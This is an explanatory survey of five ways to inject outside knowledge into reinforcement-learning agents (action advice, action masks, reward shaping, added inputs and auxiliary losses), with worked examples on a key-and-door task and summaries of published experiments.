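# Five ways to give a reinforcement-learning agent outside knowledge: action advice, action masks, reward shaping, added inputs and loss terms

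## How a reinforcement-learning agent learns, and where outside knowledge can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying them out. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated robot or a computer network, and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the result was. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the choices that led to more reward, without being shown which choices are right.

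This works slowly when rewards are rare. In many tasks the reward is zero at almost every step, so the agent gets no signal until it happens to succeed, a problem known as sparse reward (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). One remedy is to give the agent knowledge that it did not have to discover. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces this idea to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959, a proposed program that would learn by being told. The source of the knowledge, called the advisor, may be a person, a hand-written rule, another trained agent, a knowledge graph (a collection of facts that each relate one thing to another) or a language model. Its knowledge can enter at five points: the choice of action, the set of allowed actions, the reward, the observation and the training loss.

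### States, rewards and returns

At every step the environment is in some state, and the agent receives an observation of it. In a board game the observation shows the whole state, while in a maze it may show only the corridor ahead. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to success or a time limit.

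The agent aims to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, the agent gets a higher return by reaching a positive reward sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

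In the small task used as an example below, an agent stands in a room with a key and a locked door, and the goal is behind the door. Its four actions are to pick up the key, drop the key, open the door and step onto the goal. An action that does not fit the situation, such as opening the door without the key, changes nothing and uses up a step. Stepping onto the goal earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The shortest solution is to pick up the key, open the door and step onto the goal. The reward then comes on the third step, and the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. An agent that drops the key once and has to pick it up again reaches the goal on the fifth step, for a return of about 0.66. The advisor in this task knows only that keys open doors.

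The task is a simplified version of Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a standard test environment. In the original, the agent must also turn and walk, sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid, and earns nothing unless it reaches the goal in time. The drop action has no use in Door Key, but the small version keeps it because an agent that can drop a key and pick it up again can collect a badly designed bonus repeatedly.

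A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. An untrained agent might give each of the four actions a probability of 1/4, in which case it solves the task in three steps once in 64 attempts. To do better it needs some idea of what its actions are worth. The action value Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best policy in the key-and-door task, a few lines of arithmetic give the values:

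| State | Action | Q under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| No key, door locked | pick up the key | 0.81 |
| No key, door locked | open the door (nothing happens) | 0.729 |
| Key in hand | open the door | 0.9 |
| Key in hand | drop the key | 0.729 |
| Door open | step onto the goal | 1 |

An agent with these numbers would need no other information to choose its actions, since it could take the action with the highest value in every state. The values also rise towards the goal, which will matter when an advisor supplies its own numbers.

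### One learning cycle

A reinforcement-learning agent learns through a repeated cycle of five steps. The agent observes, chooses an action and receives a reward. The training program then computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the agent's estimates or choices fit the experience so far, and updates the agent's parameters to reduce it. Algorithms differ mostly in the loss they compute and the experience they can learn from.

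Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α scales each correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old one. When a neural network replaces the table of estimates, the loss is typically the square of that difference.

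If all estimates in the key-and-door task start at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent happens to find the three-step solution, only the estimate for the last step, moving onto the goal, changes. It rises to 0.5. A second success passes part of that value back one step, raising the estimate for opening the door to 0.225. The estimate for picking up the key rises above zero only with the third success, to about 0.10. Until then, the agent has no reason to prefer the key to anything else in the room. This delay is longer in longer tasks, and a good advisor can shorten it.

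A Q-learning agent usually explores by taking a random action with a small probability and the best-looking action otherwise. The update works no matter who chose the action, because the maximum refers to the best next action, not the one the agent will actually take. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method. Murphy notes that such methods can learn from actions selected by any policy, including human demonstrations.

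Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a simpler and more robust policy-gradient method, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) names it as one of two methods that dominate reinforcement learning for language models. A neural network gives each action a raw score, called a logit. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum turns the scores into probabilities, so four equal logits give four probabilities of 1/4. A second estimator, the critic, predicts the return from each state.

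The algorithm runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps and then works out, for each action taken, how much better things went than the critic predicted. This difference is the advantage, A. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. It must not go too far, because the batch of experience describes the old policy. PPO therefore takes the ratio ρ between the new and the old probability of each action and maximises the average of

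min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

with ε at, say, 0.2. If the agent opened the door with probability 0.25 and did better than expected, the objective gives no further credit once that probability has reached 0.30. The limit makes a large difference in practice. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and of −0.39 without any limit, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. The full loss also contains the critic's prediction error and, in many implementations, a bonus for entropy, the spread of the action probabilities, which keeps the agent exploring.

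PPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns from actions its own current policy chose. An advisor that overrides those choices breaks the assumption behind the ratio, because the actions no longer occur with the probabilities that the formula uses. Q-learning does not have this problem in the same form.

### The five entry points

Outside knowledge can enter at every step of the cycle before the final update, and it can enter at the choice of action in two ways. A designer first has to translate the fact that keys open doors into a form that one of these steps can use. Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, writes the fact as (key, opens, door) and shows it reaching the agent as an extra feature, a mask or a reward.

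In input augmentation, the designer adds knowledge to the agent's observation, for example as a flag that is 1 when the agent holds a key that fits the door. The agent is free to ignore the flag and has to learn from experience what it means.

An action mask applies when the agent chooses an action. It removes some actions in a given state (a hard mask) or makes them less likely (a soft mask). For example, if a door needs a key, a hard mask can remove the "open" action until the agent holds the key. Action advice also applies at this point, but it recommends an action instead of removing others. Once the agent has the key, the advisor recommends opening the door, and the agent follows the recommendation always or some of the time.

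Reward shaping adds an extra reward to the task's own, such as 0.1 for picking up the key. This bonus can change which policy is best, although potential-based shaping provably does not. An auxiliary loss enters one step later in the learning process, as a term that pulls the policy or the value estimates towards the advisor, regardless of the rewards the agent has received. One such term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the recommended action. If the advisor recommends opening the door when the agent has the key, the term is 1.39 when the policy gives that action a probability of 1/4 and 0.11 when the probability is 9/10.

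These differences appear in the first episode. The untrained agent has a one in 64 chance of finding the three-step solution. The mask leaves it only three actions at the start, which raises the chance to one in 48. Always following the advice to open the door once it has the key raises it to one in 16. An extra input, reward or loss term leaves the chance at one in 64, because these change behaviour only through later updates. Better odds at the start do not guarantee a better final result, however. A mask that removes a necessary action makes the solution impossible while the mask is in place, whereas an agent that follows bad advice only some of the time can still discover better actions.

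The routes can overlap. Najar and Chetouani use "guidance" for advice that suggests a limited set of actions and "contextual instruction" for advice that suggests exactly one. If the agent must obey, either kind of advice works as a mask, because the agent cannot take the other actions and gathers no experience of them. Advice can also enter through the reward. In work from 1992 that Najar and Chetouani's survey describes, Clouse and Utgoff gave the agent positive reinforcement for the actions that an advisor proposed. Such a bonus brings the risks of changing the reward, since the agent may learn to agree with the advisor instead of pursuing the goal.

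### What to ask of an advisor

Before choosing a route, it helps to know what the advisor outputs. A person or a rule may name an action. A trained agent can supply a probability for every action, a safety rule gives a prohibition, a human grader gives a value, and a knowledge graph gives a fact. A prohibition is already a mask, and action probabilities can go straight into a loss term, but a fact must first be translated, which can introduce errors. Timing matters too. Najar and Chetouani point out that praise for a past action carries less information than an instruction, because the agent has to take the right action before anyone can praise it.

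*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) lists accuracy, availability and consistency as properties that limit how useful an information source is. An advisor's average accuracy can be misleading. For example, an advisor for the key-and-door task might give the right action in two of the three states but recommend dropping the key whenever the agent holds it. An agent that always follows this advice will pick up and drop the key until time runs out, for a return of 0.

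Errors also come in two kinds, which Syed's experiments separate. The advisor may lack a fact, such as that the agent can pick up keys, or hold a false one, such as that keys open windows and doors need something else. With some routes, the agent can fall back on its own learning where the advisor lacks knowledge, but a mask that allows only actions the advisor has confirmed blocks every action the advisor doesn't know about. False knowledge is a particular concern with language models. *Grounding Open-Domain Knowledge from LLMs to Real-World Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2025), a survey of language models as sources of knowledge for agents, warns that their general knowledge often fits a specific task poorly and can lead to hallucinations and overconfidence.

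Some combinations are ruled out because they would take too much of a person's time. Syed's agents trained for 120,000 steps on small grid puzzles, and a person who answered one query per second would need more than 33 hours to comment on each step of a single run. Bignold and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the advisor's work. The advisor can give its knowledge in advance, as with two rules for simulated football players (if far from the ball, move closer; if near it, do something with it), or the system can store each piece of advice and reuse it. Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025) compared four routes for a single trained teacher in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, and they note that the teacher required a separate round of training.

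Finally, if the advisor will not be available after training, its influence has to fall to zero, gradually or at once, so that the agent learns from the environment alone. This process is called withdrawal. Extra rewards and loss terms are not used once training stops, although the behavior they produced may remain. An agent trained with extra inputs or masks, however, has learned to act with them in place and may behave differently without them.

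### How existing surveys divide the field

The main existing classification, by Najar and Chetouani, sorts methods by the stage at which advice enters the agent. The agent learns a value function from rewards, derives a policy from the value function, and uses the policy to choose an action, though some algorithms skip the value function. Advice can enter at the reward (reward shaping), the value function (value shaping), the policy (policy shaping) or the decision (decision biasing). Decision biasing changes only the action the agent takes, not its internal variables, so the agent learns from the advice indirectly, by experiencing the action's consequences.

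The assisted reinforcement learning framework of Bignold and colleagues is broader. It covers the whole path from the information source to the agent, and at the last step it distinguishes changes to the reward, the policy, the environment and internal settings such as the learning rate. The five routes fit into the two schemes roughly as follows.

| Route | Stage in the four-stage classification | Part changed in the assisted-RL framework |
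|---|---|---|
| Action advice | decision; policy, if a model of the advisor is combined with the agent's policy | policy |
| Action mask | decision | environment (available actions) |
| Reward shaping | reward | reward |
| Input augmentation | no stage of its own | environment (state and observations) |
| Auxiliary loss | value or policy | policy |

The fit is loose because the surveys sort methods by the part of the agent that changes, and one piece of advice can change several parts. In a 2004 system by Rosenstein and colleagues, which Najar and Chetouani place under two headings, a robot carried out a weighted blend of its own action and its supervisor's. The learning update also used the difference between the two actions. The same instruction therefore served as action advice and as something very close to an auxiliary loss.

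The four-stage survey also reports that Knox and Stone compared ways of using human grades of an agent's behaviour and concluded that "the more a technique directly affects action selection, the better it does", while techniques that interfered more with the updates to Q did worse. Najar and Chetouani offer an explanation, which the key-and-door example illustrates. The correct Q values there rise from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1 as the agent gets closer to the goal. A person who says "good" after each right action gives the same grade three times, and writing that grade into the Q values can blur the information they should carry about distance. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison concerned human grading, and the survey notes that researchers had designed some methods for such feedback without testing them on other kinds of advice.

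Bignold and colleagues argue that making an agent learn to use an advisor like any other part of its environment handicaps it needlessly, even though this approach requires no special theory. If an advisor says "left", the designer already knows what the word means and can build that meaning in. Four of the five routes do this. Input augmentation mostly does not, because the agent receives the advice as extra numbers in its observation and has to discover through trial and error what they are good for.

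## Action advice: letting the advisor influence which action is taken

With action advice, the advisor influences only which action the agent takes. The designer must decide when the advisor gives advice, how to combine its recommendation with the agent's preference, which action the agent executes, and how the learning update treats the result.

In one step of the key-and-door task, the agent holds the key, its estimates for that state are all still zero, and it has randomly chosen to drop the key. The advisor recommends opening the door. Under the simplest rule, the agent follows the advice and updates its estimate for the action it executed, not the one it had intended. If a Q-learning agent has reached the goal once before, this update raises its estimate for opening the door above zero. The next time it holds the key, it will prefer to open the door even without advice, because its estimate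 for dropping the key, which it has not tried, is still zero.

### Spending a limited amount of advice

A person cannot comment on every step, and too much advice can hinder an agent that differs a lot from its advisor. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) therefore compares four rules for when an advisor should give advice if it can do so only a fixed number of times. The advisor was a reinforcement-learning agent that had already mastered the task. It could watch the learner's states and actions but could not see or change anything inside the learner.

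| Rule | The advisor speaks when | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Early advising | any budget is left | none |
| Importance advising | the state is important enough | the advisor's own Q values |
| Mistake correcting | the state is important and the agent has announced a wrong action | the agent announces each action in advance |
| Predictive advising | the state is important and the advisor expects a wrong action | a model of the agent's behaviour, trained by watching it |

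The importance of a state is the gap between its best and its worst action, according to the advisor's Q values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In the key-and-door task, the importance is 0.081 at the start, 0.171 with the key in hand and 0.1 once the door is open. An advisor with a threshold of 0.15 would advise only in the second of these states, where the agent could drop the key. With a threshold of 0, importance advising becomes early advising.

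Torrey and Taylor tested the rules on Pac-Man with a budget of 1,000 recommendations, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Agents given a simple set of 16 features describing the maze could learn to score about 2,600 points, and agents given 7 carefully designed features could learn to score about 3,800. Random play scored 250. Torrey and Taylor turned the advice off during test games, so the scores measure how well the agents played without help.

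When advisor and learner both used the 16 features, every rule beat learning alone. Importance advising beat early advising, and the two rules that target mistakes beat both. Early advising did not significantly help the 7-feature learners, but the other three rules did, and mistake correcting worked best when the advisor spread its budget over 100 games. Imperfect predictions were good enough, as the advisor guessed the learner's next action correctly 79% of the time with the 16-feature learners and 86% with the 7-feature learners.

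An advisor can also help an agent that eventually outperforms it. Advisors with the weaker 16-feature description sped up the 7-feature learners only under the two rules that target mistakes, and those learners went on to outperform their advisors. In the opposite pairing, the stronger advisors correctly predicted the weaker learners' actions only 61% of the time, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising.

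The gains were smaller in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The advisor could make 100 recommendations, the states differed less in importance, and the advisor predicted one of three possible actions with only 44% to 59% accuracy. Mistake correcting and importance advising still tended to have a small advantage. The comparison somewhat favours them because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best one, whereas early advising had no threshold to tune. A designer with a new task would first have to find that threshold.

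If the agent's starting estimates are too high, it keeps trying new actions because they still look better than anything it has experienced, and it is slow to repeat what the advisor showed it. Torrey and Taylor therefore started their agents with low estimates.

### How far to trust the advisor

The learners in these experiments followed all the advice they received, which makes sense when the advisor has mastered the task. But a person watching a robot will sometimes press the wrong button. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) proposed a way to weigh feedback that may be wrong. The person labels actions "right" or "wrong" after the agent takes them, and the method treats each label as evidence about which action is best rather than converting it into a reward.

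The method needs one number, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label is correct. Suppose an action has received r labels of "right" and w of "wrong". If the action really is right, the probability of those labels is proportional to C^r (1 − C)^w. If it is wrong, the two exponents change places. With no prior opinion either way, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is right as

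C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ = r − w is the number of net approvals. For C = 0.8 and Δ = 2 this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With C = 0.5 the labels are coin flips, and the answer is 0.5 no matter how many there are.

Griffith and colleagues then assume that only one action per state is right, so approval of one action lowers the probability that the others are right. With four actions and two net approvals for opening the door, the probability that opening it is right becomes 0.84. To choose an action, the agent multiplies each action's probability by its own estimate of how likely that action is to be best, then rescales the products to sum to 1. If its own estimates are 0.3 for opening the door, 0.5 for dropping the key and 0.1 for each of the others, the combined probability of opening the door is 0.87. As the agent gathers experience and its estimates become more certain,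 the same labels affect its choices less.

The method, called Advise, did well in two miniature games, a 5-by-5 Pac-Man and a 4-by-4 Frogger. Its rivals all turned the labels into numerical rewards first. On a scale where 0 is an unadvised learner and 1 is the highest possible reward, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man when every action received a correct label, compared with 0.54 for a rival that added the labels to the reward. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise stayed at about the level of the unadvised learner, while that rival fell to −0.47 and another to −2.87. But when only half of the actions were labeled and 80% of the labels were correct, one rival beat Advise in Pac-Man, 0.25 to 0.13. A program supplied all the labels and made its errors at random, which is easier for a learner to handle than a person making the same mistake every time.

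In practice nobody knows C exactly. If the true value is 0.8 and the designer assumes 0.95, two net approvals give a probability of 0.997 instead of 0.94. If the designer assumes 1, a single mistaken "wrong" reduces the probability of a good action to zero. The agent then stops taking that action, and because the advisor labels only actions the agent takes, the advisor can't correct the mistake directly.

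Even so, overestimating C sped up learning in both games. With half of the actions labelled and a true value of 0.8, Griffith and colleagues tried assumed values of 1, 0.8 and 0.55. A value of 1 worked best, and 0.55 did little better than learning without labels. They warn that overestimating C can in general lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare, and recommend the closest overestimate of the true value. That is hard to do without a way to measure C, and they left estimating it during learning to future work. Tables of labels also become impractical when states rarely repeat. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, replaces the table with a neural network that learns from the labels which actions are right. In simulation, this method matched or beat its baselines on average.

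Another approach lets the advisor's uncertainty differ from one piece of advice to the next. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, represent each piece of advice by a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u that sum to 1. An advisor who does not know can set u to 1 instead of claiming that the chances are even. They tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid on which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. A person rates some cells from −2 to +2 before training, and the method adjusts the starting probabilities of the moves that lead into those cells.

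For example, suppose the advisor is half certain that a cell is a hole, so that b = 0, d = 0.5 and u = 0.5. The fusion rule lowers the probability of stepping into it from 0.25 to 0.143. After rescaling, that move has a probability of 0.16 and the other three have 0.28 each. The agent then learns normally, without further advice.

On a 12-by-12 lake, an unadvised agent reached the goal in about 607 of 10,000 episodes. Advice from a person who rated 10% of the cells raised this to 8,908 when u was 0, 4,727 when u was 0.4 and 1,908 when u was 0.8. With 5% of the cells rated and u at 0.8, the agent succeeded 629 times, barely more than without advice. These are mostly large gains for a few minutes of human effort, but the experiments varied how confident and complete the advice was, not whether it was correct. They show that weakening good advice makes it less useful, but not that uncertain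 advice is safe when it is wrong. At u = 0 the formula sets the probability of entering a supposed hole to zero, and a policy-gradient learner cannot recover an action that it never samples, so a confident mistake would work like a hard mask.

### When the learner needs a correction

Learning from an action that the advisor chose is harder for an on-policy agent. A simple policy-gradient method, such as those in the family PPO belongs to, multiplies the return that followed each action by the direction that makes the action more likely. The method relies on actions occurring as often as the policy would choose them, so that favoured actions get many updates, rare ones get few, and the average update points towards a higher return.

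An advisor distorts these frequencies. Suppose the agent holds the key, and a bad advisor always orders it to drop the key. In that state, opening the door is worth 0.9 and dropping the key is worth 0.729. The agent always drops the key and gets a positive return, so each update makes dropping the key more likely, and the agent has no experience showing that opening the door is better.

One standard correction multiplies each update by the agent's own probability of choosing the action, divided by the probability with which the action was taken. If advice raised an action's probability from 0.25 to 0.75, the update is multiplied by one third. The correction becomes erratic when the two probabilities differ greatly, because a few rare actions then get very large weights. It also cannot replace missing experience, because an agent that always follows the advice never tries the other actions.

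Q-learning is less affected by the same bad advice. Its estimate for dropping the key settles near 0.729, the correct value, and its estimate for opening the door doesn't change. One successful attempt at the door starts to move that estimate towards 0.9. Q-learning therefore doesn't need reweighted updates, but the agent still has to explore enough to try the door.

An algorithm that can learn from someone else's actions also doesn't necessarily benefit most from them. Torrey and Taylor used versions of Q-learning and Sarsa. Sarsa is an on-policy method, so its update uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes, while Q-learning uses the value of the best next action. Both methods already allow for random exploratory actions and can treat advice as a lucky kind of exploration. The Sarsa learners benefited more, which Torrey and Taylor think is probably because Sarsa takes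 exploratory actions into account more than Q-learning does.

*The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use advice with policy gradients without reweighting. The agent multiplies its probability for each action by the advisor's, rescales the products to sum to 1 and samples from the result. This combination rule comes from policy shaping, but treating the combined policy as the agent's policy in the learning update is new. The mismatch disappears because the actions now come from the policy that the update assumes.

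Suppose the agent holds the key and assigns a probability of 0.2 to opening the door, 0.6 to dropping the key and 0.1 to each of the other two actions. The advisor assigns 0.7 to opening the door and 0.1 to each of the other three actions. In the combined policy, opening the door has a probability of 0.64 and dropping the key 0.27. If the advisor assigns every action the same probability, the advice changes neither the agent's policy nor its update.

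Plisnier and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that has to find a charging station on a table without falling off. One hand-written rule made the robot turn when it came too close to the edge, and another turned it to the right angle near the charger. With their update, the robot learned faster than it did without advice. It also did better than a robot whose update didn't account for the same rules overriding its actions. Both robots received the same advice, so this second comparison isolates the effect of the correction.

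They also used advice to transfer knowledge from one task to another. An agent trained to cross a grid of five rooms advised a new agent on a similar grid in which two doors had moved. To keep outdated advice from dominating, they added 1 to each of the advisor's probabilities. Even an action recommended with complete confidence then had only twice the weight of any other. The new agent learned much faster than one without an advisor. When they moved the old agent itself to the new grid, it had great difficulty adjusting.

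### Advice that fades to zero

The multiplied policy still depends on the advisor when training ends. Policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, builds the withdrawal into the method. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, designed it to replace a reward-shaping method whose guarantee they had found to be false. The advisor gives a score to each action, such as +1 for a recommended move, but the score never enters the task's reward. The agent learns its usual Q values from the real reward and, separately, a second set of values H from the advisor's scores. (The original stores H with the opposite sign.) When it is not exploring, it takes the action with the highest value of

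Q(s, a) + ξ H(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after every episode until it reaches zero.

From that point on, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner whose estimates reflect some advised experience. Sarsa with a finite table of values converges to the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, its exploration fades to zero in the long run, and its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. PIES converges under the same conditions, however wrong the advice is. The method is therefore policy invariant in the long run, meaning that the advice doesn't change which policy the agent finally reaches. This argument puts no limit on how long convergence takes, and it does not automatically apply to neural networks.

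The scale of the scores also matters. Suppose the bad advisor scores dropping the key 1 higher than opening the door in H, while the agent's Q values are already correct and put opening the door ahead by 0.171. The agent will keep dropping the key until ξ, the weight on the advice, falls below 0.171. With ξ falling at a steady rate, this takes 83% of the withdrawal period.

Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on a 2-by-2 grid with an advisor that rewarded either moves towards the goal or moves away from it. The agent found the best policy in both cases and learned slightly faster with the good advice. On a 20-by-20 grid and a cart-and-pole balancing task, good advice gave a clearer improvement over plain Sarsa. They did not try bad advice on these two larger tasks. On the small grid, they chose the withdrawal period to suit the advisor, using 50 episodes for good advice and 5 for bad. The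 guarantee holds for either period, but a designer who does not know how good the advisor is cannot tune the speed of recovery this way.

### Language models as advisors

A language model can recommend actions in almost any task that can be described in words, even one it has not mastered. But querying it takes time and money, and its recommendations are often wrong in ways that are hard to predict. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) measured what happens when an agent consults a language model at different rates. The experiments used two tasks from BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, and two versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

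Their own method estimates, before each call, how much the possible answers would improve the agent's return. It makes the call only if that estimate, minus a margin for error, exceeds the price. They compared it with never asking, asking at every step, and asking whenever the agent is uncertain. The results for the smaller model, over 60 episodes and 20 runs, were as follows.

| When the agent asks | GoToObj: return | GoToObj: calls | GoToLocal: return | GoToLocal: calls |
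|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| At every step | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When the predicted benefit is high enough | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Constant advice was worse than none on both tasks, because the model's poor recommendations kept overriding an improving policy. Sparse advice helped on one task and made no significant difference on the other. The larger model gave almost the same results.

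The timing of the calls mattered less than keeping their number small. When Shihab and colleagues made the same number of calls at the start of each episode, without estimating any benefit, the result was statistically indistinguishable from their method in every comparison. This is less favourable to selective advice than the result of Torrey and Taylor, whose advisors could judge importance from accurate Q values. By episode 500, the advantage over never asking was no longer significant. The experiment does show that a weak advisor can help when consulted a little, even if consulting it a lot does harm. Both advisors are small models by the standards of late 2026, so the experiment is little guide to how a frontier model would do.

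Querying the language model once, before training, avoids most of the cost of querying it. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), a language model receives a description of the task and writes a complete advice policy in RLang, a formal language for giving agents prior knowledge about their environment. The program consists of conditions, such as whether an object is visible, and rules that choose an action based on them. Running the program in the environment produces demonstrations for the agent to learn from, which cost much less than human ones. The programs can be wrong, hence "Suboptimal" in the title, but a person can read them before training starts.

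Rules like these depend on the current observation. Other advice concerns the order of events, such as "fetch the key, and do not go to the door until you have it". Linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until", can express this precisely. A small program then tracks which parts of the instruction the agent has completed and recommends actions that advance the next part. The agent needs the same record of progress to learn when each recommendation applies, because the right action in a grid square can change once the agent has the key.

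### When the advice runs out or is wrong

When the advice budget is fixed, spending it early helps an inexperienced agent but leaves little for a later change in the task. Shihab and colleagues ran a pilot in which the goal moved during training, to see whether the agent would stop relying on old advice. The agent had used almost all of its budget before the goal moved, so too few calls to the advisor remained for the strategies being compared to produce different results.

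Checking advice before following it has a drawback too, because the agent can reject good advice. In the same work, the agent follows a recommendation only if a cautious estimate of the action's value comes close enough to the most optimistic estimate for any action. When Shihab and colleagues corrupted some of the answers, the check let through about 47% of the corrupted ones and 65% of the correct ones. With half of the answers corrupted, switching the check off slightly increased the return on both tasks, because the agent lost more by rejecting good advice than it gained by avoiding bad advice. An agent needs advice most when it knows little about a task, which also makes it hard for the agent to judge that advice.

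Reliable advice can also leave gaps in what the agent learns. If the advisor in the Actor-Advisor gives one action a probability of 1, the combined policy takes that action whatever the agent's own preferences are. Changing those preferences then has no effect on behaviour, so the gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing from that step about what to do there. Plisnier and colleagues regard this as an advantage for safety rules, because a rule that covers part of the environment does not disturb learning elsewhere. The advantage lasts only while the rule stays in force. The robot on the table has never had to learn to turn at the edge, so it may drive off if someone removes the rule after training.

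## Action masks: how removing actions changes learning

An action mask removes actions from the policy before the agent chooses, so the agent always executes the action it picked. This avoids the mismatch that on-policy learners face when advice overrides a choice they have already made, but only if the training program applies the mask when updating the policy as well as when choosing actions.

### How a mask changes the probabilities and the update

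A hard mask replaces the logit of each forbidden action with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the program turns the logits into probabilities. Because e raised to that power is effectively zero, the forbidden action gets a probability of 0, and the other probabilities grow in proportion so that they still sum to 1.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through a small example. An agent has four actions, each with a logit of 1. The episode ends after one action, and every action earns a reward of 1. A simple policy-gradient update changes each logit in proportion to the return. Here, it raises the chosen action's logit by 1 minus that action's probability and lowers every other logit by its own action's probability. If the agent chooses action 1 and the mask forbids action 3, the numbers are as follows.

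| | Action 1 (chosen) | Action 2 | Action 3 (forbidden by the mask) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Update without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Update with the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The zero in the last row means that the forbidden action's logit does not change, so the network never learns that the action is invalid. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that a valid action that turns out badly loses probability in later updates, while an invalid action's logit stays the same. This does no harm while the mask is in place, but it matters a great deal if the mask is later removed.

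The masked update is still a correct policy gradient. The policy gradient theorem requires action probabilities to change smoothly with the network's parameters. Masking meets this requirement because, in any given state, it either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are smooth. Huang and Ontañón conclude that the update is the gradient of the masked policy. The Actor-Advisor uses the same idea, and a hard mask is the special case in which the advisor gives forbidden actions a probability of 0 and all other actions equal probabilities.

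The theorem shows only that the update points towards a higher return with the mask in place. It doesn't cover how the network would act without the mask, or whether the mask is correct. Syed proves that masking a necessary action lowers the best return the agent can reach. A mask built from the rules of a game avoids this problem, but one built from a rule of thumb or a language model's answers may not.

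Some actions are continuous quantities, such as the force of a motor, and have no separate logits to replace. For these, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) proposes rescaling the network's output to fit the allowed range. If forces can run from −1 to 1 but only −0.4 to 0.4 is currently safe, an output of 0.5 becomes a force of 0.2. The simple version of this method requires the allowed range to have the same centre as the full range, so it can exclude some safe actions.

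### Soft masks

A soft mask subtracts a penalty c from an action's logit instead of replacing the logit. This multiplies the action's unnormalized probability by e^(−c). With four equal logits and a penalty of 2 on one action, that action has a probability of 0.043 and the others have 0.319 each.

With a soft mask, the discouraged action's logit still receives updates, so the agent can learn to override the mask. If it tries the action and does well, the updates can raise the raw logit by 2 and cancel the penalty. The agent can therefore recover when the mask wrongly discourages a good action, which it can't do with a hard mask. A larger penalty slows this recovery. With a penalty of 10, the agent would try the action about once in 66,000 visits to the state, so in a short training run the soft mask would have almost the same effect as a hard one.

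Some researchers use "soft" and "hard" masks to mean something else. In *VAM* (2026), which trains language models to play chess, a move outside the mask ends the attempt and incurs a fixed reward penalty. The mask is soft if the penalty is finite and hard in the limit where it is infinite. This method changes the reward rather than the logits, and it affects the agent only when the agent makes a forbidden move.

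How a program implements a hard mask can also determine whether training works. In *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020), an agent with a hard mask quickly earned high rewards, but training broke down after about 1.5 million steps. The network had put all of its probability on an invalid action. Once the mask removed that action, every entry was minus infinity and there was no probability left to rescale. Huang and Ontañón's version avoids this because it edits the raw logits, so the valid actions keep finite values.

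### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

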